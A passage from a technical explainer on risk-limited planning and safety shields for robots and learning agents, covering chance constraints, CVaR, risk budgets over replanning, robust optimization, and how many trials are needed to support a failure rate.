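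The normal model could equally be wrong. If a mechanical backup really does keep the deceleration above 2 m/s², the cart can safely brake at 25 m, and braking at 31.8 m wastes 6.8 m. Both approaches depend on what happens in the tail of the distribution, the rare stops with very weak brakes. The proof assumes that the tail ends at 2 m/s², and the chance constraint assumes that it follows a normal curve.

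Confirming with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million stops without a crash, which is even longer than testing the van's route B would take. Until then, the risk estimate depends on the model. The last column of the table shows that if the true standard deviation is 0.35 m/s² instead of 0.3, the risk is about 2.3 times the limit in the first row and 23 times the limit in the last.

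A normal distribution is also unbounded, so under this model no distance makes the cart perfectly safe. The same problem affects the controls in Barbosa and Löfberg's work, because their vehicle corrects for disturbances as they occur. A normally distributed disturbance can take any value, so the correction can too. Barbosa and Löfberg can therefore only limit the probability that a command exceeds what the vehicle can deliver.

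### The average of the worst cases

A chance constraint limits the probability of a crash, regardless of how severe the crash is. If the cart starts braking 21.7 m from the wall and its brakes deliver 2.20 m/s², the average for the weakest 1% of stops, it hits the wall at about 2 m/s. Another cart's brakes might deliver exactly 3 m/s² on 99% of stops and nothing on the rest. A limit of 1 crash in 100 stops allows that cart to start braking 16.7 m from the wall, and when its brakes fail, it hits the wall at the full 10 m/s.

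Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 1%:

CVaR_α(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)]/α }

The best z is the value at risk, which is the loss that X exceeds with probability α. The formula gives the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero.

For the cart, let X be the shortfall in braking, which is the required deceleration, 50/d, minus the deceleration delivered. If the CVaR of X over the worst 1% of cases may not exceed zero, the plan can rely on only 2.20 m/s² instead of 2.30. The cart then needs 22.7 m instead of 21.7, and its chance of a crash falls to about 0.4%. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) proves that a plan that meets such a limit for the worst fraction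 α of cases fails with probability at most α. The cart whose brakes sometimes fail completely can't meet the limit at any distance.

CVaR is also better than value at risk for combining risks. Suppose two independent carts each have a 0.8% chance of a crash. At the 1% level, each cart's value at risk is zero. But the chance that at least one crashes is about 1.6%, so the pair's value at risk is above zero and exceeds the sum of the individual values. Akella and colleagues explain that the CVaR of a combination never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts.

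However, CVaR doesn't reflect how losses are distributed within the tail, so a rare disaster can go unnoticed. The worst 5% of trips lose 10 minutes on average if each loses 10 minutes, but also if 1 trip in 1,000 loses 500 minutes and the others lose none.

Enwerem and colleagues tested a CVaR planner on a simulated robot arm that pushed a box into a shelf slot. The slot left 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but its position was uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12 mm. With a CVaR limit on the worst 5% of outcomes, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials and never touched the outside of the shelf. With the limit on the worst 50%, it succeeded in 55% and touched the outside of the shelf in 27%. The stricter limit worked better because a collision could ruin the attempt.

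The evidence is thin, though. Each setting had 11 trials, so the gap between 82% and 55% is three trials. The reported 50% success rate for a comparison planner, which used only its best guess of the slot's position, isn't possible with 11 trials. The CVaR planner simulated only 16 possible slot positions for each candidate plan, so its "worst 5%" was the single worst result. It also enforced the CVaR limit by penalizing violations, which by the paper's own account does not guarantee that the limit holds.

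### Dividing a risk budget over a plan

A plan with many steps can fail at any of them. If γ₁ to γ_N are the risks allowed at each step, Boole's inequality gives

P(failure at any step) ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_N

so a planner can keep the total risk below a budget by dividing the budget among the steps. Each step then gets its own safety margin.

Dividing the risk budget equally is simple but often wasteful. Suppose the cart must stop at two walls in turn, with a total risk budget of 1%, and always has 40 m in which to stop at the second. With 0.5% for each wall, it must start braking 22.4 m before the first. But the risk at the second wall is only about 3 in a billion, so the planner can assign almost the whole 1% to the first and start braking at 21.7 m. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) automates this reasoning. After each round of planning, its algorithm compares the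 risk allowed at each step with the risk used, moves unused risk to the steps where the allowance limits performance, and plans again.

Barbosa and Löfberg criticize such two-stage methods because they may not converge, even to a locally best plan. Their own planner divides the risk while the vehicle is moving, using a single optimization at every decision to choose the division, the planned controls and one of 125 precomputed rules for correcting deviations. The function Φ⁻¹ makes this problem hard to solve, so they replace the function with a slightly conservative approximation.

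Barbosa and Löfberg tested their method on a simulated vehicle that had to get around an obstacle with a total risk of at most 15% over ten steps. The fastest version took 0.35 seconds per decision on average, compared with 224 seconds when the computer solved the problem separately for each of the 125 rules. They don't guarantee that the problem will still have a solution at the next decision, whereas methods based on proof get that guarantee from a verified fallback.

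The way a planner divides its risk budget can also change how dangerous the plan is. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, shows this with conformal prediction, which sets safety margins from a model's past errors instead of an assumed distribution. He simulated 120 four-step runs of a system and recorded the model's errors. The margin at each step was one of the largest errors recorded for that step, such as the largest where the allowed risk was 4% and the fourth largest where it was 7%. A planner then chose the largest constant input that kept the predicted output, plus the margin, below a limit of 0.7. Calafiore divided the same total risk budget of 22% among the steps in three ways.

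| Risk allowed at steps 1 to 4 | Average input chosen | Average chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| 5.5% at each step | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The output rises during the run, so it comes closest to the limit at the last step. Allowing more risk at that step shrinks the margin that matters most. The first division gave a 47% larger input than the third, but also about seven times as many violations.

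All three violation rates are far below the 22% budget. Even the chance that the output strayed outside the margins at any step, in either direction, was about 6%. Most of the gap between 6% and 22% comes from the small sample. Such margins, set from 120 runs, carry an average risk of 8.3%, summed over the four steps, but Calafiore's result can guarantee only that the risk is below 22%, with 91 to 93% confidence. The rest of the gap comes from Boole's inequality, which counts a run twice if it strays at two steps.

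A planner that weighs risk can also be more cautious than its limit requires. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, simulated a robot among six pedestrians, with a limit of 5% on the chance of a collision at each planned step. The highest risk on its planned paths was 0.9%. They then ran three planners in parallel, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and used the boldest plan whose estimated risk was below 5%. The average journey time fell from 18.2 to 16.1 seconds.

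### Spending the budget only once

Most planners replan after every step, and if each new plan gets the full risk budget again, the total risk can exceed the limit. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, give the example of a racing car with two sharp curves ahead and a 10% limit on the chance of a crash. Both curves are safe at 70 mph. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first at 100 mph, or the second at 90. The planner's first plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70, which uses the whole 10%. If the car survives the first curve, the planner replans with a new 10% limit and takes the second at 90. The total chance of a crash is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. With plans that look N steps ahead, the risk can reach N times the limit in the worst case.

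To solve this, Huang and colleagues give the planner a risk budget. The planner starts with a budget ρ₀, adds a small allowance δ at each step, and subtracts the risk of every action it takes. It also subtracts the risk of an emergency stop after that action, so that the budget always covers one. If no plan fits within the remaining budget, the vehicle brakes. Huang and colleagues prove by induction that the chance of a collision within T steps is at most ρ₀ + δT, provided that the probabilities are right. The racing car would have no budget left after the first curve and would take the second at 70 mph.

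This planner was compared with three others in 1,000 simulated trials in which a vehicle met another turning left at a junction. The limit on collisions was 1%.

| Planner | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh 1% budget each time | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, assuming the most likely future observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Replans with a running risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

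The planner with a running budget used almost exactly the risk it was allowed, but its cost was less than 1% lower than that of the planner with a fresh budget. The fresh-budget planner did not exceed its risk limit because the scenario contained only one risky event. In a harder scenario with three trucks and a risk limit of one in a million, the running budget reduced the cost by 9.6%. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 trials, but so few trials can't verify a limit of one in a million. Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles.

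Repeated planning still weakens guarantees in newer work. Enwerem and colleagues bound the risk of a whole task by adding up the risk allowed each time the robot plans. Their robot arm is meant to replan every 0.05 seconds, so with a 5% limit per plan, the bound reaches 100% after 20 plans, or one second, and no longer guarantees anything.

### Who sets the price of failure

Designers usually choose a planner's penalties, often by trying several values. Barbosa and Löfberg combined their limit with a penalty on risk and ran the vehicle with penalty weights of 1 and 10. The higher weight produced longer paths that kept further from the obstacle. The designers of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, chose how heavily to penalize a near collision relative to an unnecessary alert.

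An article in Tech Briefs criticizes penalties on failure as arbitrary and says they can't explicitly limit the probability that a mission fails. The planner it describes, which Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata developed at Caltech for NASA, works from a limit on that probability instead.

But limits can be just as arbitrary. Mustafa and colleagues chose their three risk levels as a proof of concept and deferred the question of how to set a limit to future work. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, minimized the distance a Mars rover would have to drive after landing, subject to a limit on mission failure that the user supplies. Huang and colleagues, however, chose their limit of one in a million because it corresponds to roughly one collision per year of operation, which they say is comparable to the record of human drivers in trailer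 yards.

Defenders of assigning a penalty to failure can reply that every risk limit implies one. Ono and Kuwata's own planner puts its limit into a Lagrangian, where the multiplier λ acts as a penalty on failure. An owner who allows the cart a risk of 1 in 100 is treating a crash as no worse than losing about 106 metres of braking room. If the van's owner sets a limit that leaves only route A, they are setting the penalty for failure at 40,000 minutes or more, since A and B tie at 40,000. Stating the penalty openly also helps keep decisions consistent. If braking room is twice as valuable on a busy factory floor as on a quiet one, using the same limit on both implies twice the penalty for the same crash on the busy floor.

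The reply doesn't always work when the planner has only a few options. Suppose that, in place of route D, the van has a new route C that takes 9 minutes and fails on 1 trip in 20,000. With a limit of 1 in 15,000, the planner chooses C. Preferring C to A means accepting the risk to save 1 minute, which makes sense only if a failure is less bad than a 20,000-minute delay. Preferring C to B means giving up 3 minutes to halve the risk, which makes sense only if a failure is worse than a 60,000-minute delay. No single weight on failure justifies both preferences. The limit has led to a poor decision, because choosing between A and B by coin toss would carry the same risk as C and take only 8 minutes on average.

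For the cart, the penalty for a crash may only need to be roughly right. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 metres per crash cuts crashes to about a tenth and adds only 2.4 m of braking room, so an owner who can't decide between the two values gives up little by choosing the higher one.

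## What theory says about the size of the loss

The 2.4 m that a more cautious cart gives up depends on how its brakes vary, but some results about the loss hold for any machine. The most basic is that removing actions can't improve the best available plan if the planner's model is correct, because a planner with the full list can still choose any plan that uses only proved-safe actions.

Restricting a planner to proved-safe actions doesn't reduce performance when the best plan uses only those actions. If roadworks slowed route B to 11 minutes and D to 12, keeping the van on A would lose no time. But excluding even one action can ruin a task. The early driverless cars that found no gap they classified as safe could not use the highway.

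Between these extremes, the loss at each step limits the total. Suppose a task has N steps, and at each one the planner takes a proved-safe action that is at most ε worse than the best action, counting its effect on later steps. The total loss compared with the best plan is then at most N × ε. For example, a van that makes 30 turns, and always has a proved-safe turn within 5 seconds of the best, loses at most 150 seconds. The proof works backwards from the last turn, where the loss is at most 5 seconds. Each earlier turn adds at most 5 seconds to the loss from later turns.

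A planner that doesn't account for its safety filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which can cause the jerky motion described earlier. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment during training, so the agent learns from what happens after each correction. Their theorem on perfect filters therefore holds even though the agent has no information about safety. The theorem also assumes that conditions don't change over time, and it doesn't establish how long learning takes.

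### Why fewer options can help when the model is wrong

Suppose the van's planner knows that route A takes 10 minutes. It can also choose from 20 unfamiliar side routes, each of which actually takes 12 minutes. Its estimates for the side routes are independent and normally distributed around 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate.

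Each side route has a 16% chance of looking faster than A, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 97%. The average trip therefore takes 11.9 minutes, compared with 10 for a planner restricted to A. If the estimates improved to a standard deviation of half a minute, the unrestricted planner would choose a side route less than once in 1,000 trips, and the restriction would have almost no advantage. If one side route really took 8 minutes, a well-informed planner would beat the restricted one by 2 minutes.

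*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies this problem, in which a planner exploits errors in a learned model. It examines a shorter planning horizon as a remedy. Shortening the horizon gives less weight to distant rewards, which reduces the number of policies (rules that give an action for every situation) that could come out best. On randomly generated problems, with models learned from 5 to 50 short runs, intermediate horizons worked best, and the best horizon lengthened as the model improved. A bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 explains this pattern. As *POMRL* (2022) describes it, part of the loss is due to short-sightedness and part to model error, and the part due to model error vanishes as data accumulate.

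These results are about planning horizons, so they apply only partly to safety checks. A check tends to reject actions whose effects engineers understand poorly, and those are probably also the actions whose value a planner is most likely to overestimate. But it also rejects well-understood actions that come too close to an obstacle, and rejecting those does not improve the planner's performance.

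### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004) deals with plans that depend on many uncertain quantities. A worst-case plan allows for all of them being at their worst at once, which may be extremely unlikely. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner choose a number Γ and guard against any Γ of them being at their worst together:

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (largest total of dⱼxⱼ over any Γ items) ≤ b

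Here xⱼ ≥ 0 is how much of item j the plan uses, aⱼ is its usual cost per unit, dⱼ is the largest possible increase in that cost, and b is the limit. With Γ = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty, and with Γ equal to the number of items it plans for the full worst case. If the original problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, so is the protected version.

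Suppose the van must cross 20 junctions to reach a hospital by a fixed time. Each junction takes between 1 and 3 minutes, and 2 on average. For the last column, we also assume that each takes either 1 or 3 minutes, with equal probability and independently of the others.

| Slow junctions allowed for (Γ) | Time allowed | Chance of arriving late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes | 41% |
| 5 | 45 minutes | 13% |
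| 10 | 50 minutes | 0.6% |
| 15 | 55 minutes | 0.02% |
| 20 | 60 minutes | 0 |

Guarding against 10 slow junctions instead of 20 halves the spare time, from 20 minutes to 10, in return for a 0.6% chance of arriving late. The planner doesn't need the exact distribution. If the n deviations are independent and symmetric, the chance of breaking the limit is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n)

which for Γ = 10 and n = 20 gives 8.2%, a safe but loose bound.

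The saving grows with the number of uncertain quantities. To push the bound down to 1%, the planner must guard against delays at about 14 of 20 junctions, but only 136 of 2,000. The cart gains nothing because its brakes are its only uncertain quantity. The saving also depends on the uncertain quantities being independent. If bad weather slowed all 20 junctions together on half of all days, a van that allowed 50 minutes would be late on half its trips.

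### When a price and a limit give the same plans

The previous section's route C, which takes 9 minutes and fails on 1 trip in 20,000, was the best single route under a limit of 1 in 15,000, but the planner would not have chosen it under any penalty for failure. On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and travel time on the vertical axis, each route is a point. For any penalty, routes with the same total of travel time and expected penalty lie on a straight line, and the planner picks the point on the lowest such line. It can therefore pick only points on the lower edge of the group. C lies above the line from A to B, so some other route has a lower total under every penalty.

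Randomizing removes the difference. If the van takes B on two thirds of its trips and A on the rest, its risk is exactly 1 in 15,000 and its average time is 7 minutes 20 seconds, against 9 minutes for C. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves that this works for tasks of fixed length in general. If the planner may choose a policy at random before setting out, the curve of lowest cost against risk is convex, so it never bulges upwards. A mixture of at most two deterministic policies is optimal, and the planner can find both by searching for the right penalty on risk. Without randomization a gap can remain; for the van it is 1 minute 40 seconds.

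An owner may still object that the mixture meets the limit only on average. On days when the draw selects B, everyone on the road faces a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Similar results hold for learning agents. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that penalties and limits lead to the same best value if some policy meets the limits with room to spare. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends this to policies that don't randomize, under a condition that roughly requires that no single outcome in the environment has a positive probability. Small random differences in the situation can then replace randomization by the policy.

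However, the same best value does not guarantee the same plan. With a penalty of 40,000 minutes per failure, A and B tie, so every mixture of them is optimal, including B on every trip. Only the limit determines that two thirds is the right share. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the robot never visits the region with the lower reward. If the two rewards are equal but lower than the reward for the base, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If both are higher than the reward for the base, it gains nothing by returning there. If all three are equal, every policy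 earns the same reward, so maximizing reward does not ensure that the robot meets its requirements.

Their solution is to keep adjusting the rewards while the robot operates, raising the reward for whichever region it has neglected. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run, with nearly the best performance. It does so by switching between policies, each of which may fail the requirements on its own.

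The cart has none of these problems. Its braking distance is a convex function of its crash risk for risks below one half, so each risk limit corresponds to one penalty on risk and one plan.

### Plans that fail on purpose

A limit on failure doesn't restrict how the failures happen. A planner that minimizes average cost over all runs includes the failed ones, whose cost can be low. For example, a delivery robot that fails by never leaving its starting point uses no battery power, which lowers the average battery use.

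*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a problem with one decision between two actions. One has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the robot must succeed at least 25% of the time, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. The robot then deliberately chooses the action that always fails in half of all runs, although always choosing the other would double the success rate at the same cost per attempt.

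Their proposed alternative minimizes only the cost of successful runs. If it simply ignored the cost of failures, the planner could lower the average by making high-cost runs fail. Their method therefore also excludes successful runs whose cost exceeds a certain amount.

They compared the two approaches on a simulated wheeled robot that had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles and had to succeed in at least 60% of runs. They scored each approach by the total speed commanded, averaged over 1,000 runs, where lower was better.

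| Map | Failed runs, standard method | Failed runs, new method | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Slit in the obstacle | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Scattered balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Under the standard method, failed runs had near-zero cost because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Under the new method, the robot failed while attempting risky shortcuts, and its successful runs had 1 to 24% lower cost than those under the standard method. On the map with the slit, allowing the standard method more risk did not lower the cost of successful runs and only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed put.

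Allowing 40% of runs to fail exaggerates the problem. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, giving up on purpose could save only about 0.1% of the average cost, unless a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. A penalty equal to the true damage of a failure would also prevent giving up on purpose wherever that damage exceeds the saving.

The same kind of limit can also remove any reason for caution after a first failure. The optimal policy in the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues must keep track of whether the system has already left its safe set, because after that it minimizes only cost. Once a room had fallen below the minimum temperature, there would be no reason for a heating system run this way to warm it again.

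### Why limits on each step don't limit the whole task

Many planners limit only the risk of each step. If each of N steps independently carries a risk p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which approaches 1 as N grows. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, a task of 1,000 steps fails 63% of the time.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. The first two each offer a choice between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of failure, and the third carries an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking both optional risks gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If the limit for the whole task is 20%, the machine may take one of them, for a total of 19%, but not both. Whether the risky action is acceptable at the second stage depends on what happened at the first, so a shield that uses only the current state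 cannot determine whether to allow it.

Giving the shield a memory of past events solves only part of the problem. Suppose a machine is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, and each room offers a safe action and one that always fails. The probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A plan that takes the failing action in only one room meets this limit, while a plan that takes it in both rooms always fails. When the machine enters a room, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done in the other. If the shield allows the failing action in both rooms, the limit can be exceeded, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable plan.

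Heck and colleagues prove that the conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. It disappears when the limit is zero, because a shield that checks one action at a time can then block every unsafe plan and allow every safe one. This is an advantage of restriction, at least where engineers have an exact model.

When the limit on the chance of failure is above zero, a shield has to specify in advance the situations in which the agent may use up the allowed risk. Heck and colleagues build such shields from recorded choices, adding one permission at a time and keeping it only if the riskiest plan the shield then allows stays within the limit. They tested the shields on agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell below gives the share of the agent's actions that a shield allowed, followed by the resulting chance of failure.

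| Task and limit | No avoidable risk allowed | Added risk limited at each step | Whole task checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 77%, 0% | 100%, 48% | 79%, 1% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 21%, 0% | 100%, 24% | 66%, 20% |
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 2%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 20%, 10% |

In the first task, the shield with per-step limits let every action through, and the agent failed 48 times as often as it was allowed to. In the third task, the same shield was as strict as one that allowed no avoidable risk. The whole-task shield met the limit each time, but the amount of freedom it added varied widely. It added almost none for an agent that acted at random in the drone task. The share of allowed actions is also only a rough guide to performance, because blocking one action may matter more than blocking many others.

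### What trials can support and what proofs assume

All of these limits need probabilities, and the numbers of trials quoted earlier for testing them follow from a simple rule. If a machine fails with probability p per trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

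n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The last column below applies this to the cart, if it makes 1,000 stops a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time for one cart |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 years |

A single failure during the test raises the number of stops required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Even a cart ten times safer than the claim has a 26% chance of at least one crash in 3 million stops. A hundred carts could finish the test in a month, but the result is valid only if their brakes, floors and software are alike and the test conditions match those of later use. Strictly, the count restarts after any change to the planner.

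Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of tests they need by testing parts separately. If the cart crashes only when its main brake and its backup both fail, and each fails independently less than once in 1,000 stops, a few thousand tests of each are enough to support a crash rate near one in a million stops. But this estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the brakes fail independently. If flooding disabled both brakes once in 100,000 stops, crashes would be ten times as frequent as claimed, and 3,000 tests would have only a 3% chance of including such a flood.

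A proof avoids the need to estimate how often the planner fails, but it can't establish its own assumptions. In general,

P(failure) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

For the cart, the assumption is that the brakes always decelerate it by at least 2 m/s². Supporting this assumption by testing alone takes as many stops as supporting an equally strong claim about crashes.

Still, it helps to move the question from the planner to the brakes, because a test bench can run brakes day and night without a wall, and the results remain valid when engineers change the planner. Neither the proof nor the bench tests can reveal a missing assumption, such as that the sensors always detect the wall.

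Some gaps between a model and reality come from mathematical approximation, and computation can close them. Schmid and colleagues (2026) bound how much safety a planner can lose by treating continuous positions as cells on a grid. On a regular grid, the loss shrinks in proportion to the cell size.

Only measurement can show whether the model's numbers are right. In the previous section's example, the deceleration from braking fell below 2 m/s² on about 4 stops in 10,000. About 7,000 brake tests, the number of stops made in a week, would have had a 95% chance of exposing the false assumption.

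## Simulation experiments with learning agents

A simulated machine can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, so researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without a safety measure and count the failures. The agents in these experiments use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shift towards actions that earn more. Without a safety measure, an agent learns which actions are dangerous mainly by taking them and failing. A safety filter prevents most of those failures, but it also changes the experience the agent learns from.

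### The Munich benchmark

In 2022 and 2023, Krasowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich ran the first side-by-side test of replacement, projection and masking. One task was to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The other was to hold a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moved only in a vertical plane, so six state variables described it. The team tested five learning algorithms on each task, with ten random seeds per algorithm.

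All three methods used the same precomputed safe set. An action passed the check if every state it could lead to at the next step was in the set. None of the restricted agents had a safety violation. The unrestricted agents had violations during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

Replacement gave the highest average reward on the quadrotor across the five algorithms. It swapped each rejected action for a random proved-safe one, and it intervened much less often than projection. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. Its version for continuous actions works only where the set of safe actions is close to a box.

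Performance also depended on how the agent learned from corrections. After a correction, the simplest learning rule credits the result to the action the agent proposed, not the one the drone took. The agent then has little reason to stop proposing dangerous actions, because the filter corrects them without a penalty. When Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward at every intervention, both replacement and projection earned their highest rewards and needed the fewest interventions. Both also beat the average of the unrestricted agents.

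That result is consistent with the rule that removing actions can't improve the best available plan, because many of the unrestricted agents had not found that plan. The average covers five algorithms, one of which learned much faster than the others. The tasks also favoured restriction because the reward was highest at a point inside the safe set, so staying safe and doing well were nearly the same thing. Restriction could reduce performance far more for a drone rewarded for racing past obstacles.

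### Restriction and learning speed

The restricted agents in Munich earned more reward than the unrestricted ones at the start of training, and their reward levelled off at about the same time or sooner. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that having fewer actions to try speeds up learning. They add that an unrestricted agent sometimes has the advantage, because taking unsafe actions helps it learn how the environment behaves.

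*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) found a larger benefit from shielding in two small grid worlds, with results averaged over five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava, on tiles that had a 10% chance of moving it sideways. One shield blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of ending in lava, and the other set the limit at 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and slipped into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

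In the second world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield allowed only actions that were safe whatever the opponent did. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the shield's model directly from the simulated environment, so the model is exact. The unshielded agent had to learn by trial and error what was already built into the shield. Much of the gain in learning speed may come from this extra information, which engineers would rarely have about a real machine.

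### Shields built from limited data

Without an exact model, engineers have to estimate the probabilities from recorded transitions. A best-estimate shield uses the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. A robust shield puts an interval around each frequency and uses the most dangerous values inside it.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set the width of the interval with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. The margin on either side of the observed frequency is

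η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data and δ is the allowed chance that the true probability lies outside the interval. Suppose a model has 50 uncertain transitions, and engineers want 95% confidence in all of them together. Each transition then gets δ = 0.05/50 = 0.001. If an action has never led to failure in 10 tries, the shield must still allow for a failure probability of up to 62%. After 1,000 tries, the figure is 6.2%. A shield with a 5% limit would block the action until the data included it about 1,520 times, even if it were perfectly safe.

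Better statistical methods can reduce this conservatism without new data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is much narrower for rare events. With this interval, the action in the same example would qualify as safe after about 150 tries.

The experiments compared robust shields, best-estimate shields and shields with exact probabilities on two versions of each of three tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. The estimates came from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, and every setting had three training seeds. Best-estimate shields often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. Robust shields met that level but earned less reward when data were scarce. With more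 data, their rewards approached those of the exact shields.

In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the safety requirement, so the agent had no approved way to act.

The tests alone are weak evidence of safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on 15 episodes at a time, and 15 episodes without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 18%. Their proof is stronger evidence. It applies whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they were meant to do with 95% confidence.

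### Learning from records alone

Collecting those samples can itself be dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from records of an earlier policy instead of experimenting. Galesloot and colleagues added robust shields to two offline methods and tested them on four tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They reported the average result and the average of the worst 10 runs, which is the CVaR for the worst 1%.

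With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better on both measures. With large ones, the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar rewards. Shielding helped most in Pacman (about 118,000 states), where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

A second task, Frozen Lake, shows that an agent can stay safe without making progress. The agent must cross an 8-by-8 grid of ice without falling into a hole. With little data, the shielded agents avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded agents also failed to reach the goal and took unsafe actions, so the shield was an improvement.

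The shields also used a complete list of possible transitions, though not their probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that offline methods of this kind don't always assume such knowledge. Some of the shields' advantage may come from that list.

### The cost of caution and the cost of ignorance

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) improve the shield while the agent trains. Every 1,000 episodes, their program re-estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if, under the most dangerous plausible probabilities, the agent could still have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

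They repeated each experiment 100 times on five tasks. In the most revealing task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that could pull it in. Later checkpoints were riskier, and the agent could leave early through an exit. The table gives results for the final policies.

| Shield | Steps it looked ahead | Average reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
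| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned probabilities | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned probabilities | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Exact probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The agent without a shield weighed risk in a simple way, through a strong penalty for failure during training. It still crashed in almost every episode. Brorholt and colleagues explain that frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. A larger penalty might have worked better, so the result is stronger evidence against this penalty than against risk weighting in general.

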